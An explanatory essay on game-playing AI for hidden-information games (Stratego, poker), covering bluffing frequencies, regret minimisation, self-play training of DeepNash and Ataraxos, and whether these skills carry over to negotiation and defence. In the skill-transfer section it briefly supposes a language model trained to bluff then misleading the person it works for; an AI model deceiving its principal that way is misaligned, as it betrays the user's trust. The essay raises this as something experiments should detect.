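# Whether bluffing and sacrifice learned by game-playing AI carry over to business and defence

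## Hidden information, bluffs, sacrifices and three senses of carrying over

In a game with hidden information, one player knows something relevant to a decision that another does not. The best-known example is poker, where each player sees only their own cards. Another is Stratego, a board wargame whose pieces face away from the opponent. Game theorists also call this imperfect information. Chess and Go do not have it, because both players see the whole position. Computer programs now beat leading human players at poker and Stratego. They learn mostly by self-play, which means practising against copies of themselves. Nobody instructs them to deceive, but they learn to bluff, keep their strong pieces hidden, and sometimes give up a piece to find out what the other side has.

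Negotiators, network defenders and generals also face hidden information, so the people who build these programs tend to suggest that the programs will be useful in those fields. The latest example is Ataraxos, a Stratego program from researchers at MIT, Carnegie Mellon, New York University and Stanford. Zewe (2026) wrote in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, an MIT News article, that the system could someday help people outwit opponents in situations like military manoeuvres, and that developers could adapt it to business negotiations or cybersecurity.

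*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), the researchers' own paper, claims less. It names financial markets, military conflict and negotiations as settings where hidden information matters, but its conclusion that practical AI is now within reach applies to many strategic problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". A simulator is a program that reproduces the rules and outcomes of a situation so that an agent can practise in it.

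The simulator must be fast because self-play takes an enormous amount of practice. Ataraxos finished 163 million games in its main training run, on a simulator that the team designed for roughly 10 million board updates a second. People would need more than 18,000 years to complete that many one-hour practice negotiations one after another. The simulator must also be accurate because an agent learns whatever its simulator rewards. The Stratego rulebook settles the result of every encounter, so a programmer can copy the game exactly. No such rulebook exists for a merger or a blockade. Somebody would have to decide what each side can do, what it knows and how much it values each outcome, and any wrong guess would become part of the training.

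(The US Office of Naval Research supported four of the six authors. That shows military interest in the work, which is not the same as evidence that it will help.)

DeepMind made a similar claim four years earlier for its Stratego program, DeepNash. The company's announcement, *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022), said that DeepNash's learning algorithm had the potential to go far beyond two-player games and "address large-scale real-world problems". It gave the peaceful example of managing traffic so that drivers spend less time on the road. The hope is much older than either program. The research paper, *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022), quotes John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, as saying that "real life consists of bluffing,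 of little tactics of deception".

### The two games

Two players play Stratego on a 10-by-10 board. Pieces cannot enter two blocks of squares in the middle, called lakes. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the four nearest rows, which can be done in more than 10^33 ways. The opponent can see each piece's position but not its type.

The players then take turns to move one piece, usually by a single square. A piece that moves onto an enemy piece starts a battle. The players reveal both pieces, and the lower-ranked one normally leaves the board. If the ranks are equal, both leave. The ranks run from the Marshal (10), General (9), Colonel (8) and Major (7) down to the Miner (3), the Scout (2) and the Spy. The Spy is the weakest piece that can move, but it captures the Marshal if it attacks first. Bombs never move and defeat every attacker except a Miner. Scouts can move any distance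 in a straight line, and because each side has eight of them, players usually use them to identify enemy pieces. A player wins by capturing the enemy Flag or leaving the opponent without a legal move. A shorter variant, Barrage Stratego, gives each side only eight pieces.

A piece that captures another stays on the board with its rank exposed, so a player may reasonably decline a capture to keep a strong piece's rank hidden.

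In Texas hold'em, the form of poker that most AI research uses, each player receives two private cards, and the dealer turns up five shared cards in stages. The players bet between stages. A player who faces a bet can call (match it), raise it, or fold and give up the hand. If everyone else folds, the last player takes the pot without showing any cards. Otherwise the best five-card hand wins. Researchers have concentrated on the two-player, or heads-up, game, often in its no-limit form, where a player may bet everything they have at any time. There are only 1,326 possible private hands, far fewer than the possible hidden setups in Stratego.

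Theorists also use a toy version called Kuhn poker, which is small enough to solve by hand. The deck has one King, one Queen and one Jack. Each of the two players puts 1 into the pot and receives one card, and the rules allow a single bet of 1.

A bluff, in either game, is an action that makes a weak position look strong, or a strong one weak, so that the opponent makes a mistake. Perolat and colleagues call these positive and negative bluffing, and give an example of each from DeepNash's games against people. In one game, DeepNash chased an enemy Colonel with an unrevealed Scout, as a player would with a Marshal. The human opponent brought up the Spy to ambush the supposed Marshal, and the Scout captured the Spy. In another game, DeepNash moved its Marshal in a way that the opponent took for a weak piece's bluff, and the opponent lost a Colonel by attacking it. The researchers say they use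 words like "deception" for convenience, because a human observer would naturally describe the moves that way. The definition above likewise concerns an action's effect on the opponent's judgement and requires no intention to deceive.

### How often to bluff

In game theory, bluffing is mostly a question of how often to bluff, rather than of nerve or a talent for reading people. A very small betting game is enough to show why.

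Two players, a bettor and a caller, compete for a pot of 1. The bettor is equally likely to hold a winning hand or a losing hand, and knows which. The caller holds a middling hand that beats only the losing one. The bettor can check or bet 1. If the bettor checks, the players compare hands and the better hand wins the pot. If the bettor bets, the caller can fold, which gives the bettor the pot, or call by adding 1, in which case the better hand wins the pot and both bets.

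The bettor should always bet with a winning hand, since checking earns 1 and betting earns at least 1. The only remaining choice is how often to bet with a losing hand.

Consider the caller's position after a bet. Folding earns nothing. Calling earns 2 if the bet is a bluff (the pot, plus the bettor's 1) and loses 1 if it is not. Write q for the share of bets that are bluffs. Calling and folding are equally good when

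2q − (1 − q) = 0, which gives q = 1/3.

If bluffs make up less than a third of the bets, the caller should always fold, and if they make up more, the caller should always call. A bettor who wants to leave the caller without a profitable answer must land on a third exactly. Winning and losing hands are equally common and every winning hand bets, so a bettor who bluffs with a fraction b of the losing hands produces a bluff share of b/(1 + b). Setting this equal to 1/3 gives b = 1/2. **The bettor should bluff with half of the losing hands, and then one bet in three is a bluff.**

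The caller's frequency comes from the bettor's side. With a losing hand, checking earns nothing. A bluff earns 1 when the caller folds and loses 1 when the caller calls. If the caller calls with probability c, the two options are equally good when

(1 − c) − c = 0, which gives c = 1/2.

So the caller should call half the time. If the caller called less often, the bettor would gain by bluffing with every losing hand, and if the caller called more often, the bettor would stop bluffing and bet only good hands.

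This example illustrates most of the terms the research uses. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each situation. "Always bet a winning hand, bet half of the losing ones" is a policy. It is also a mixed strategy, because it chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. The two players' policies together form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. The game is zero-sum because the players divide a fixed pot, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In a general-sum game, both sides can gain, as in a sale that suits the buyer and the seller, or both can lose, as in a war that ruins two countries.

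At equilibrium the bettor earns 0.75 a round on average. A winning hand earns 1 when the caller folds and 2 when the caller calls, for an average of 1.5. A losing hand earns nothing on average, because bluffs only break even. Bluffing raises the earnings from winning hands, because the caller cannot rule out a bluff and so calls half the time. The bettor would earn only 0.5 by never bluffing, since an observant caller would always fold, or by bluffing with every losing hand, since the caller would always call.

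The shortfall of 0.25 in each case is the exploitability of the bettor's policy, which is how much an opponent who knows the policy but can't see the cards could win beyond what equilibrium play allows. An equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game has an exploitability of zero, which is why Stratego and poker researchers aim for it. Perolat and colleagues explain in their announcement that a perfectly unexploitable Stratego player would win at least half its games over time against anyone, and would come down to half only against an equally perfect opponent. Equilibrium play protects against the worst case, but it doesn't necessarily win as much as possible from a weak opponent. Against a caller who folds too often, for example, the bettor would win more by abandoning equilibrium and bluffing all the time.

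The example also shows why decisions are hard to evaluate when information is hidden. In chess, a player can judge a move by the position it leads to. Sokota and colleagues point out that under hidden information, the value of a decision also depends on what the player would have done in other circumstances. In the example game, a bet with a winning hand is worth 1.5 only because the bettor would sometimes have made the same bet with a losing one. One of the team told MIT News that the more a player bluffs, the more the opponent expects it, "and the less each bluff is worth".

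If the bet doubles to 2 and nothing else changes, a call earns 3 against a bluff and loses 2 against a winning hand. The caller is indifferent when 3q − 2(1 − q) = 0, or q = 2/5. Since q = b/(1 + b), the bettor should bluff with b = 2/3 of the losing hands. A bluff still earns 1 if the caller folds but now loses 2 if the caller calls. The bettor is therefore indifferent to bluffing when (1 − c) − 2c = 0, so the caller should call only a third of the time.

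| Pot | Bet | Losing hands to bluff with | Share of bets that are bluffs | How often to call | Bettor's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 2/5 | 1/3 | 5/6 |

When the bet is s times the pot, the bettor bluffs with a fraction s/(1 + s) of the losing hands and the caller calls with probability 1/(1 + s). The correct rate of bluffing therefore depends on the stakes, and a fine for exposed bluffs would also change it.

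A player who learns the perfect policy for one set of stakes can therefore lose by keeping it at another. Suppose a caller has learned to call half the time and still does so when the bet is 2. The bettor's best response is to stop bluffing, which raises the bettor's average from 5/6 to 1 a round. If instead the bettor keeps an old habit of bluffing with only half of the losing hands, the caller can fold every time and cut the bettor's average from 5/6 to 3/4.

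### What a lost scout buys

The value of giving up a piece for information can also be calculated, with simpler arithmetic. Suppose a Stratego player has two routes to the enemy Flag that look alike, but the safe one wins the game and the other loses it. Without more information, the player has to guess and wins half the time.

The player could send a Scout ahead instead. The Scout is lost, but its loss shows which route is safe. Suppose that being a Scout short lowers the later chance of winning from 1 to 0.8. The player now wins with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5, so the sacrifice gains 0.3. It would break even if losing the Scout lowered the chance of winning by 0.5, because scouting and guessing would then both win half the time. A sacrifice for information gives up something of value to learn what the opponent is hiding. It is a good move when the information raises the chance of winning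 by more than the lost piece lowers it.

The value of the information depends on how uncertain the player was beforehand. If earlier moves had already made one route 90% likely to be the safe one, guessing would win 0.9 of the time. Giving up a Scout worth 0.2 would then be a mistake, since 0.8 is less than 0.9, and the break-even value would fall to 0.1. A program therefore needs some estimate of what the opponent is hiding before it can tell a good sacrifice from a waste. Some programs use a separate network, called a belief model, to estimate the hidden facts from what the player has observed. DeepNash makes its trades without one. In one game that Perolat and colleagues describe, it was behind by a Major and a Colonel but had located most of its opponent's strongest pieces. It still estimated its chance of winning at around 70%, and it went on to win.

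Scouting is more attractive in Stratego than it might be elsewhere because a Bomb cannot move, so a player who has found one knows where it is for the rest of the game. A network defender who notices a probe, by contrast, can move the trap. If the opponent always rearranged the danger at random after the Scout's loss, the player would be guessing again with a piece missing and would win with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which is worse than not scouting. If the danger stays put with probability r, and otherwise ends up on either route with equal chance, a player who trusts the Scout wins with probability 0.4(1 + r). That is better than guessing without scouting only when r is above a quarter. The sacrifice can therefore be worthwhile even when the opponent often moves the danger, but judging whether it is requires a rough estimate of r, which the rules of Stratego don't provide.

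### Three things that might carry over

"Carrying over" from games to business or defence can mean transferring the trained strategy, the training method or a general skill. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for another.

**Strategy transfer** means using a policy trained in one setting, unchanged, in another, as the caller did by continuing to call half the time after the bet doubled. For a program like Ataraxos, direct transfer to business or defence is mostly impossible. The network that chooses its moves takes in the squares of a Stratego board and outputs a piece and a destination, so it cannot take in a contract clause or a convoy. Sensible tests of strategy transfer therefore stay close to the original game. Researchers can freeze a trained policy and then change the payoffs or a rule, or bring in opponents quite unlike the ones it practised against. A match against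 people is already a modest test of this sort for a program that has only played itself. Good evidence of transfer would be a frozen policy that does nearly as well in the altered setting as one trained for it, and that a determined opponent cannot exploit.

**Method transfer** means using the same training recipe to learn a new policy for a new setting. Solving the two equations again with a bet of 2 is a simple example, because the same procedure works but gives entirely new numbers. Sokota and colleagues used the techniques behind their Stratego program to build others for Barrage Stratego, the cooperative card game Hanabi and *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. They call all of these programs Ataraxos, but they trained a separate agent for each game.

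Apart from Stratego itself, the paper reports victories over top human players only in Barrage, which is Stratego with fewer pieces, although Zewe wrote in the press account that the system also outperformed them in other strategic games. In *dou dizhu* the opponents were earlier programs, and in Hanabi the system's scores were compared with those of earlier programs. These are still good results for the method, and they cover a wide range of games, from Stratego, a wargame, to Hanabi, a cooperative card game. But all four games have complete rules, so none of them tests whether anyone can build an accurate simulator of something that is not a game.

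On a close reading, the makers also mostly claim method transfer. Zewe writes of adapting the system, and DeepMind's promise in its announcement was for the learning algorithm, not the trained player. The difference has mattered in practice. DeepMind released code for the algorithm in 2022 so that other researchers could try it, but when the Ataraxos team later asked for a match against DeepNash itself, DeepMind replied that the program's code no longer worked.

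To show method transfer into business or defence, a team would first have to train an agent in a simulation of the new problem and show that it beats the best existing way of handling that problem, which might be a rule of thumb or an experienced person. The team would then have to show that the advantage survives outside the simulation, where the other side has options that the programmers did not think of. An agent can succeed in simulation and still fail in the field. In the betting game, for example, an agent trained on a simulator with the wrong bet size would look flawless there.

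**Skill transfer**, the most ambitious sense of carrying over, means performing better in an untrained setting because of what was learned in a game. People usually mean this when they say that poker teaches one to negotiate. A board-game network cannot attempt it, for the reason given above, but a language model can, because it reads and writes text and so can both play poker and negotiate the price of a used car.

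It is also the hardest of the three to demonstrate. A model that plays poker well and bargains well may do both because of its general ability, so a correlation between the two scores proves little. Convincing evidence would require comparing two copies of the same model, only one of which has trained on the game, on a task that neither has practised. Ideally a third copy would get an equal amount of training on something without bluffing, since extra training of almost any kind might make a model more careful or better at following instructions. The researchers would also need to check what improved. A higher profit in bargaining could come from concealing a reservation price (the worst price a party would accept) more skilfully, or from making fewer arithmetical mistakes. The same comparison could also detect unwanted carry-over, for example if a model that had practised bluffing opponents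 then misled the person it was working for.

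## How self-play training produces bluffs

What these programs could carry over from a game depends on what they learned in training, and their training doesn't reward bluffing as such. Sokota and colleagues score each of Ataraxos's practice games as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The program gets no credit for capturing a Marshal or misleading its opponent. Poker programs likewise learn from the chips they win or lose.

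In self-play training, each player shifts towards whatever has been scoring better. Bluffing develops because a predictable player loses. If the bettor in the earlier betting game never bluffs, the caller learns to fold more and more often. Once the caller always folds, any bet with a losing hand takes the pot, so the bettor learns to bluff more. Eventually the bettor bluffs often enough that calling becomes profitable.

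Getting these shifts to settle at the right frequencies is difficult. Each shift can prompt another indefinitely, and the training methods below differ mainly in how they prevent that.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced the method behind the best-known poker programs. Regret is how much more a player would have earned by acting differently if everyone else's actions had stayed the same. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) illustrates it with rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar. A player who shows rock against paper loses a dollar. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won a dollar, so the player's regret is 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. The player then chooses the next action with probabilities proportional to these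 regrets, which are 1/3 for paper and 2/3 for scissors.

In general, the program keeps a running total R(a) of the regret for each action a. Its next policy is

probability of a = R⁺(a) ÷ (the sum of R⁺ over all available actions),

where R⁺(a) equals R(a) if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If no total is positive, the program gives every action the same probability.

Poker has far too many complete plans for a program to keep a regret total for each. Zinkevich and colleagues instead keep a separate total for each decision point, defined by the player's own cards and the betting so far. They weight each regret by the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices would lead to that point if the player were trying to reach it, which is why they call the regret counterfactual. They proved that a player's regret over the whole game cannot exceed the sum of the positive regrets at its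 decision points, so the program can work on each point separately.

The betting game is small enough to run by hand. A bet of 1 makes a poor demonstration because tossing a coin at both decisions is already the equilibrium. With a bet of 2, the equilibrium is for the bettor to bluff with 2/3 of losing hands and the caller to call 1/3 of the time.

This example assumes that the bettor always bets a winning hand and that each round consists of two deals, one where the bettor has a winning hand and one where the bettor has a losing hand. If the bettor bluffs with probability b and the caller calls with probability c, a bluff is worth (1 − c) − 2c = 1 − 3c to the bettor, and a check is worth 0. Over the two deals, calling is worth 3b − 2 to the caller, and folding is worth 0. An action's regret is its value minus the average value of the policy the player used.

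Both players start by choosing at random. In round 1, a bluff is worth −0.5 and the bettor's policy averages −0.25, so the regret is −0.25 for bluffing and +0.25 for checking. The caller's figures are the same, with calling in place of bluffing and folding in place of checking. Only checking and folding now have positive total regret, so in round 2 the bettor never bluffs and the caller never calls. But because the caller never calls, a bluff in round 2 would have earned 1. This raises the total regret for bluffing to 0.75, while the total for checking stays at 0.25, so in round 3 the bettor bluffs with three out of four losing hands.

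| Round | Losing hands bluffed | Bets called | Total regret afterwards: bluff, check | Total regret afterwards: call, fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −0.25, 0.25 | −0.25, 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.75, 0.25 | −2.25, 0.25 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 0 | 1, −0.5 | −2, 0.25 |

The bettor then bluffs with every losing hand in rounds 4, 5 and 6. By round 7, the caller has missed enough profitable calls to start calling 80% of the time.

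The average of the policies over all the rounds converges to equilibrium, although no single round here is close to it. Neller and Lanctot say people misunderstand this point more than any other about the method. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that if both players' average regret is below some small number ε, their average policies form an equilibrium to within 2ε. Their upper limit on average regret is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the limit takes four times as many rounds. In the betting game, the averages approach 2/3 and 1/3.

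The rule is also unsafe to use against real opponents. Neller and Lanctot point out that an opponent who knew the rule could make the same calculations and exploit each round's bias before the player corrected it. Programs therefore run the rule in self-play and use only the resulting average policy in real games.

Zinkevich and colleagues tested the method on heads-up limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet. The full game has nearly 10^18 states, so they grouped similar hands together to reduce the number to about 1.65 × 10^12. After 2 billion rounds, which took less than 14 days on four processors, the resulting strategy would lose at most 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand in the simplified game, compared with 750 thousandths for a player who folds every hand. The researchers note that an opponent in the full game might do better by making distinctions that the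 grouping removed. A strategy computed from a simplified model of a negotiation would have the same problem, probably in a worse form.

Later programs also calculated during play. *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* describes two poker AIs that started from a "blueprint" policy computed in advance and refined it while playing people. Nebel and Mattmüller report in their *Game Theory* university lectures that one such program used 25 million processor-core hours and filled gaps in its blueprint overnight.

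Stratego is too large for this approach. In its basic form, counterfactual regret minimisation stores numbers for every action at every decision point, and Perolat and colleagues put the largest games solved that way at about 10^14 decision points. Stratego is larger by more than a hundred orders of magnitude. A neural network can handle positions that were not in its training, but averaging networks is awkward. The program has to either store all its past versions, which takes a great deal of memory, or train another network to imitate their average, which introduces errors. For Stratego, it is much more convenient if the latest policy is good on its own.

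### Why plain self-play goes in circles

The latest policy in plain self-play is often not a good one. The simplest demonstration is matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins 1 if the sides agree, and the mismatcher wins 1 if they differ. At equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time.

Suppose the matcher starts at 60% heads and the mismatcher at 50%, and each moves 10 percentage points a round towards whichever side is currently winning more often for it. The mismatcher moves towards tails to avoid the matcher's heads, and the matcher follows. By the time the mismatcher turns back towards heads, the matcher already shows tails more often than heads. After five rounds the matcher shows heads only 20% of the time, which puts it 30 points from equilibrium, up from 10 at the start. Smaller steps make the spiral slower, but even with vanishingly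 small steps the players circle the equilibrium without approaching it.

A Stratego program that learned this way might bluff far too often at one stage of training and hardly at all at another. Beating its previous version would be little evidence that it had improved, because each strategy in the cycle beats the one before it.

### DeepNash's moving reference point

In 2022, Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind changed the reward to stop the players from cycling through the same strategies. Their algorithm, Regularised Nash Dynamics, starts with almost any reference policy and repeats three steps.

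1. Change the reward so that each player pays for departing from the reference policy.
2. Let both players learn in the changed game until their policies stop moving.
3. Make the policies they have reached the new reference, and start again.

The changed reward is

ordinary reward − η log(p/p₀) + η log(p′/p₀′).

Here p is the probability with which the player chose its action, and p₀ is the reference policy's probability for the same action. The symbols p′ and p₀′ are the same quantities for the opponent. A player loses reward by choosing an action more often than the reference does, and η sets the size of this penalty. The last term adds the opponent's penalty to the player's reward, which keeps the game zero-sum.

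In the second step, an action's probability rises if the action does better than the player's average and falls if it does worse. In the original game, this would produce the same circling. Perolat and colleagues show that in the changed game, the distance to a single resting point shrinks exponentially. That point is not yet an equilibrium of the original game, so the third step is needed.

The example is matching pennies with η = 0.2 and a reference in which both players show heads 99.9% of the time. The first cycle settles with one player showing heads 89.6% of the time and the other 26.3%. These numbers are consistent with a matcher and a mismatcher who each win or lose 1 per round. Against 26.3% heads, the matcher would gain about 0.47 on average by showing tails and lose 0.47 by showing heads, so in the ordinary game it would switch to tails. But it already shows tails 10.4% of the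 time, about a hundred times as often as the reference, so the adjustment subtracts 0.2 × log(104), or about 0.93, from its payoff each time it shows tails. After the adjustment, heads and tails both give it roughly −0.45, so it has no reason to change how often it shows each.

The new reference is much less lopsided. Solving the same equations again gives the two players heads probabilities of about 47% and 39% after the second cycle, and 48% and 50% after the third. After the fourth, both players are within one percentage point of equilibrium.

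DeepNash applies the same three steps with a neural network in place of the exact calculation. It keeps η at 0.2 and changes the reference every 10,000 learning steps at first, and less often later. The network gives every legal move at least a tiny probability, including blunders. Since a Stratego game can last for hundreds of moves, an opponent could move pieces back and forth harmlessly and wait for a blunder. DeepMind therefore made the program drop any move with a probability below 3%. Always playing the most probable move would have made the program predictable.

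The team also added some hand-written rules after watching games against people. Under one rule, DeepNash treated a piece as not being the Spy if it could have attacked a known Marshal but didn't. It also applied this reasoning to its own pieces, to track what a human opponent could have worked out, and stopped making some bluffs that its earlier moves had contradicted. The rules made no significant difference when DeepNash played a copy of itself without them, and seemed to help only against people. Self-play had not exposed those mistakes because a copy did not exploit them as a person would.

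DeepNash trained on 1,024 nodes of Google's AI chips and played about 5.5 billion games. Sokota and colleagues, relying partly on the memory of one of DeepNash's makers, estimated that this cost between $3 million and $4.5 million at 2025 prices.

### How Ataraxos trains

Ataraxos uses two networks. A setup network places the 40 pieces one at a time, and a move network plays from the resulting position. Each game's outcome trains both. The networks depend on each other. When Sokota and colleagues replaced the learned setups with random ones, the program improved much less. Random setups are weak, and training on them also made the move network mispredict where hidden pieces were, because its predictions depend on the opponents it has practised against.

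In each training round, 16 graphics processors play about 5 million moves. The program estimates how much better or worse each move turned out than predicted, and the move network learns only from the quarter of moves with the largest differences. The team found that this made each round about 2.5 times faster and improved the final level of play, but it has not yet established why play improved.

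The main protection against circling is a penalty for straying from a random policy, which picks one of the program's movable pieces at random and then a random legal move for it. Ataraxos uses this same reference policy for moves throughout training, whereas DeepNash's reference keeps changing. The penalty gets weaker as training goes on.

The pull toward random play has to weaken during training because random play is a poor way to play Stratego. With a weaker pull, though, large updates would restart the circling, so the team shrinks the updates as well. In the published schedule, the strength of the pull falls from 0.05 to about 0.002 over roughly 42,000 rounds, and the learning rate, which governs the size of the updates, ends at a twentieth of its starting value.

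The program stayed underdeveloped when the team weakened the pull too slowly. When they weakened it too quickly, the program improved fast but then lost the variety in its play. This left it little capacity to learn more, and it was often easy to exploit. It might still bluff, but an opponent could learn to predict when it would do so.

The practice rules did not have to match the real ones exactly. Online matches end in a draw after 200 moves without a battle, but the team trained Ataraxos with a limit of 100 and got better results, possibly because the shorter limit discouraged dawdling. This slightly qualifies the earlier point about accurate simulators, though the team deliberately changed one rule it knew, which is very different from not knowing the rules.

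Ataraxos's main training run took a week on 16 H100s, Nvidia's data-centre processors, and training its belief model took another four days on four H100s. Together, they cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. The team estimates that the main run cost about 1/500 as much as DeepNash's and used about 1/30 as many games. Part of the saving came from the fast simulator, but Ataraxos also learned more from each game, since it needed fewer of them.

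### Guessing the hidden pieces and searching

The move network can play on its own, but in matches Ataraxos uses it as the starting point for a search, which requires a belief model.

The belief model is a third network, which Sokota and colleagues train after the other two. They record every position as the final program plays against itself, so they know the true identity of each hidden piece. The belief model receives only the information available to one player and learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces one at a time. It can then generate complete possible arrangements of the enemy army, producing likelier ones more often.

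Before each move, the search does the following.

1. It draws a set of possible enemy arrangements from the belief model. The number is about 1,000 divided by the number of legal moves, so with 25 legal moves it draws about 40.
2. It tries each legal move against each arrangement and plays on until 40 moves have passed, with the move network choosing for both sides. This takes about 1,000 short games in all.
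3. It averages the network's estimates of the positions that each candidate move leads to.
4. It makes one more training-style update, for the current decision only, and picks a move at random from the updated policy.

On a single H100 this takes about 1.26 seconds a move. The last step is the important one for bluffing. A chess program can search for the best move and play it. If a Stratego program did that, it would throw away the randomness that makes its bluffs believable. Ataraxos instead chooses the new policy that maximises

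average estimated value − 0.002 × (distance from random play) − 0.02 × (distance from the move network's policy).

Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Suppose the move network gives a bluff a 10% probability and a quiet move the other 90%, and the search scores the bluff 0.05 higher on the scale from −1 to 1. If random play favours neither move, the formula raises the probability of the bluff to about 57%, which still leaves the opponent unable to count on a bluff.

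### What happens without each part

Sokota and colleagues measured what the search contributes by changing parts of it and comparing the Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The last column below gives each version's expected score against the full program, calculated from the rating differences with the usual Elo formula.

| Version | Elo | 95% interval | Expected score against the full program |
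|---|---|---|---|
| Full search | 2218 | 2177 to 2266 | 50% |
| Search with an uninformed belief model | 2148 | 2108 to 2188 | 40% |
| No search | 2095 | 2091 to 2100 | 33% |
| Search not held close to the move network | 1733 | 1701 to 1761 | 6% |

The percentages are only a rough guide. The researchers warn that Elo is a flawed measure for Stratego, partly because so much randomness in play can narrow the margins between players.

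Without search, the program has no explicit model of the hidden pieces, yet it still reaches 2095. Much of its handling of hidden information must therefore happen inside the move network. The network does get help from a record of the game, which includes which enemy pieces have threatened, fled from or declined to attack others. Self-play has taught it to act on that record without requiring it to identify a piece.

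Search adds 123 points, and 53 of them remain with the uninformed belief model, so looking ahead helps even with crude guesses about what the opponent is hiding. This model assumes that the opponent arranged and moved everything at random, so it uses only what the rules exclude. For example, it rules out a Bomb if the piece has moved, but it infers nothing from a piece running away. Learning what moves suggest about a piece accounts for the other 70 points, although the two intervals overlap slightly, so the true gain could be a good deal smaller.

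The most surprising result is 1733, 362 points worse than not searching. The team got this result by removing only the penalty for moving away from the move network's policy. In the example above, the odds in favour of the bluff would become e^25 to 1, so the program would bluff every time because of a 0.05 difference in the estimates. Each estimate is based on about 40 short games, so an error of that size is quite plausible.

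Random error probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Sokota and colleagues attribute it to overfitting. The short games all model the opponent on the move network, so an unrestrained search finds moves that exploit that network's peculiarities, which another opponent doesn't share. The belief model has a related weakness, since it learned to guess hidden pieces from Ataraxos's own games alone. The team tried to reduce this by randomly switching off parts of the belief model during training, a common technique that discourages a network from relying on narrow patterns.

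Ataraxos estimates what would work best against a player like itself, not against the particular opponent it faces, and then adjusts its strategy only part of the way towards that estimate. Limiting the adjustment seems to be much of what makes the search useful against other players. The method may not carry over to business or defence, because a business rival or an enemy commander may differ from the program's practice partner far more than one Stratego player differs from another.

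### General-purpose methods do better than expected

For years, researchers believed that games with hidden information needed specially designed learning algorithms. The obvious alternative was a policy-gradient method, which adjusts a network in small steps to make high-scoring actions more likely. These methods are standard for tasks with a single learner, but in games with hidden information they had a reputation for cycling through strategies without settling on one, and papers mostly included them as weak baselines.

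Rudolph, Lichtlé, Sokota and colleagues tested that belief in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025). They noticed that the update rule later used in Ataraxos favours better actions, keeps some randomness and limits the size of each change. Ordinary policy-gradient methods, such as the widely used 2017 algorithm PPO, have parts that do the same, so they may only have needed better settings.

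A fair test required measuring exploitability exactly in games of a reasonable size, and few tools could do this. The team wrote one for five games: a version of liar's dice, and four versions of noughts and crosses or the board game Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Each game has millions of decision points, and the tool calculates a policy's exploitability in less than two minutes.

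The team compared three general methods with four specialised ones, including DeepNash's algorithm and a neural-network relative of counterfactual regret minimisation. For every method in every game, they tried 50 combinations of settings three times each, then ran the best five ten more times each from fresh starting points, for a total of 7,000 training runs.

The general methods had the lowest exploitability overall and were about equal to one another. DeepNash's algorithm and one other specialised method matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. The method related to counterfactual regret minimisation was uncompetitive in all five games. Results were similar when the trained programs played each other. Earlier researchers probably missed the general methods' strength partly because the settings that work keep play much more random than is usual when a program learns alone. Sokota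 told MIT News that the field had also not done the engineering needed to measure the algorithms rigorously (Nadis, 2026, *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*).

One adaptation of counterfactual regret minimisation to neural networks did badly, but this doesn't show that the poker researchers were wrong to use the method. The original version remains very good for games small enough to store in a table, and Rudolph and colleagues used a version of it to calculate the near-perfect opponents for their comparison.

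The researchers also acknowledge limits to the finding. Four of the five games resemble each other, and the researchers tested only one version of each specialised approach, although dozens exist. All the methods were probably still improving when training stopped at 10 million steps. One of the researchers helped to invent one of the methods, which could have biased how the team tuned its rivals, so they published every run and invited others to find better settings.

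*A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method in self-play can approach an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with imperfect information. The proof covers the best policy found during training, which need not be the last one. The equilibrium is that of a slightly altered game, much like the resting points in DeepNash's cycles.

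This is encouraging for method transfer. Rudolph and colleagues list research on network security, radar jamming and aerial combat that already uses the specialised algorithms, and they expect simpler ones to work at least as well there. A team with a new problem may be able to start from standard software instead of designing its own algorithm, though it would still have to supply the simulator. The experiments and the proof cover only zero-sum games.

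## What Stratego and poker agents do, and how they fared against experts

The training methods all aim for equilibrium play, but nobody can say in advance what that looks like in a game as large as Stratego. Experienced players have customs about when to bluff and what to hide. The programs never learned these customs and broke some of them. Matches against experts are the main evidence on whether the programs or the customs were right.

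### Huge bets and early bets in poker

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus, a program that plays heads-up no-limit hold'em. In January 2017, it played 120,000 hands against four leading specialists over 20 days. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018) reports that it won an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand. The big blind, the larger of the two compulsory bets that open each hand, was $100, so Libratus finished about $1.77 million in chips ahead.

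Libratus sometimes bet several times the size of the pot, which professionals seldom did. The earlier betting game suggests why this can be right. If the bettor bets five times the pot and bluffs with five out of six losing hands, their average rises to 11/12, from 3/4 with a pot-sized bet. Nearly half of those huge bets are bluffs. Unlike the bettor in that game, a real player doesn't always know who has the better hand, so huge bets make most sense when the player's own hand is either very strong or close to worthless.

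Each night, Libratus also worked out better replies to bet sizes that the professionals had used against it, so a weakness they found one day could be gone the next.

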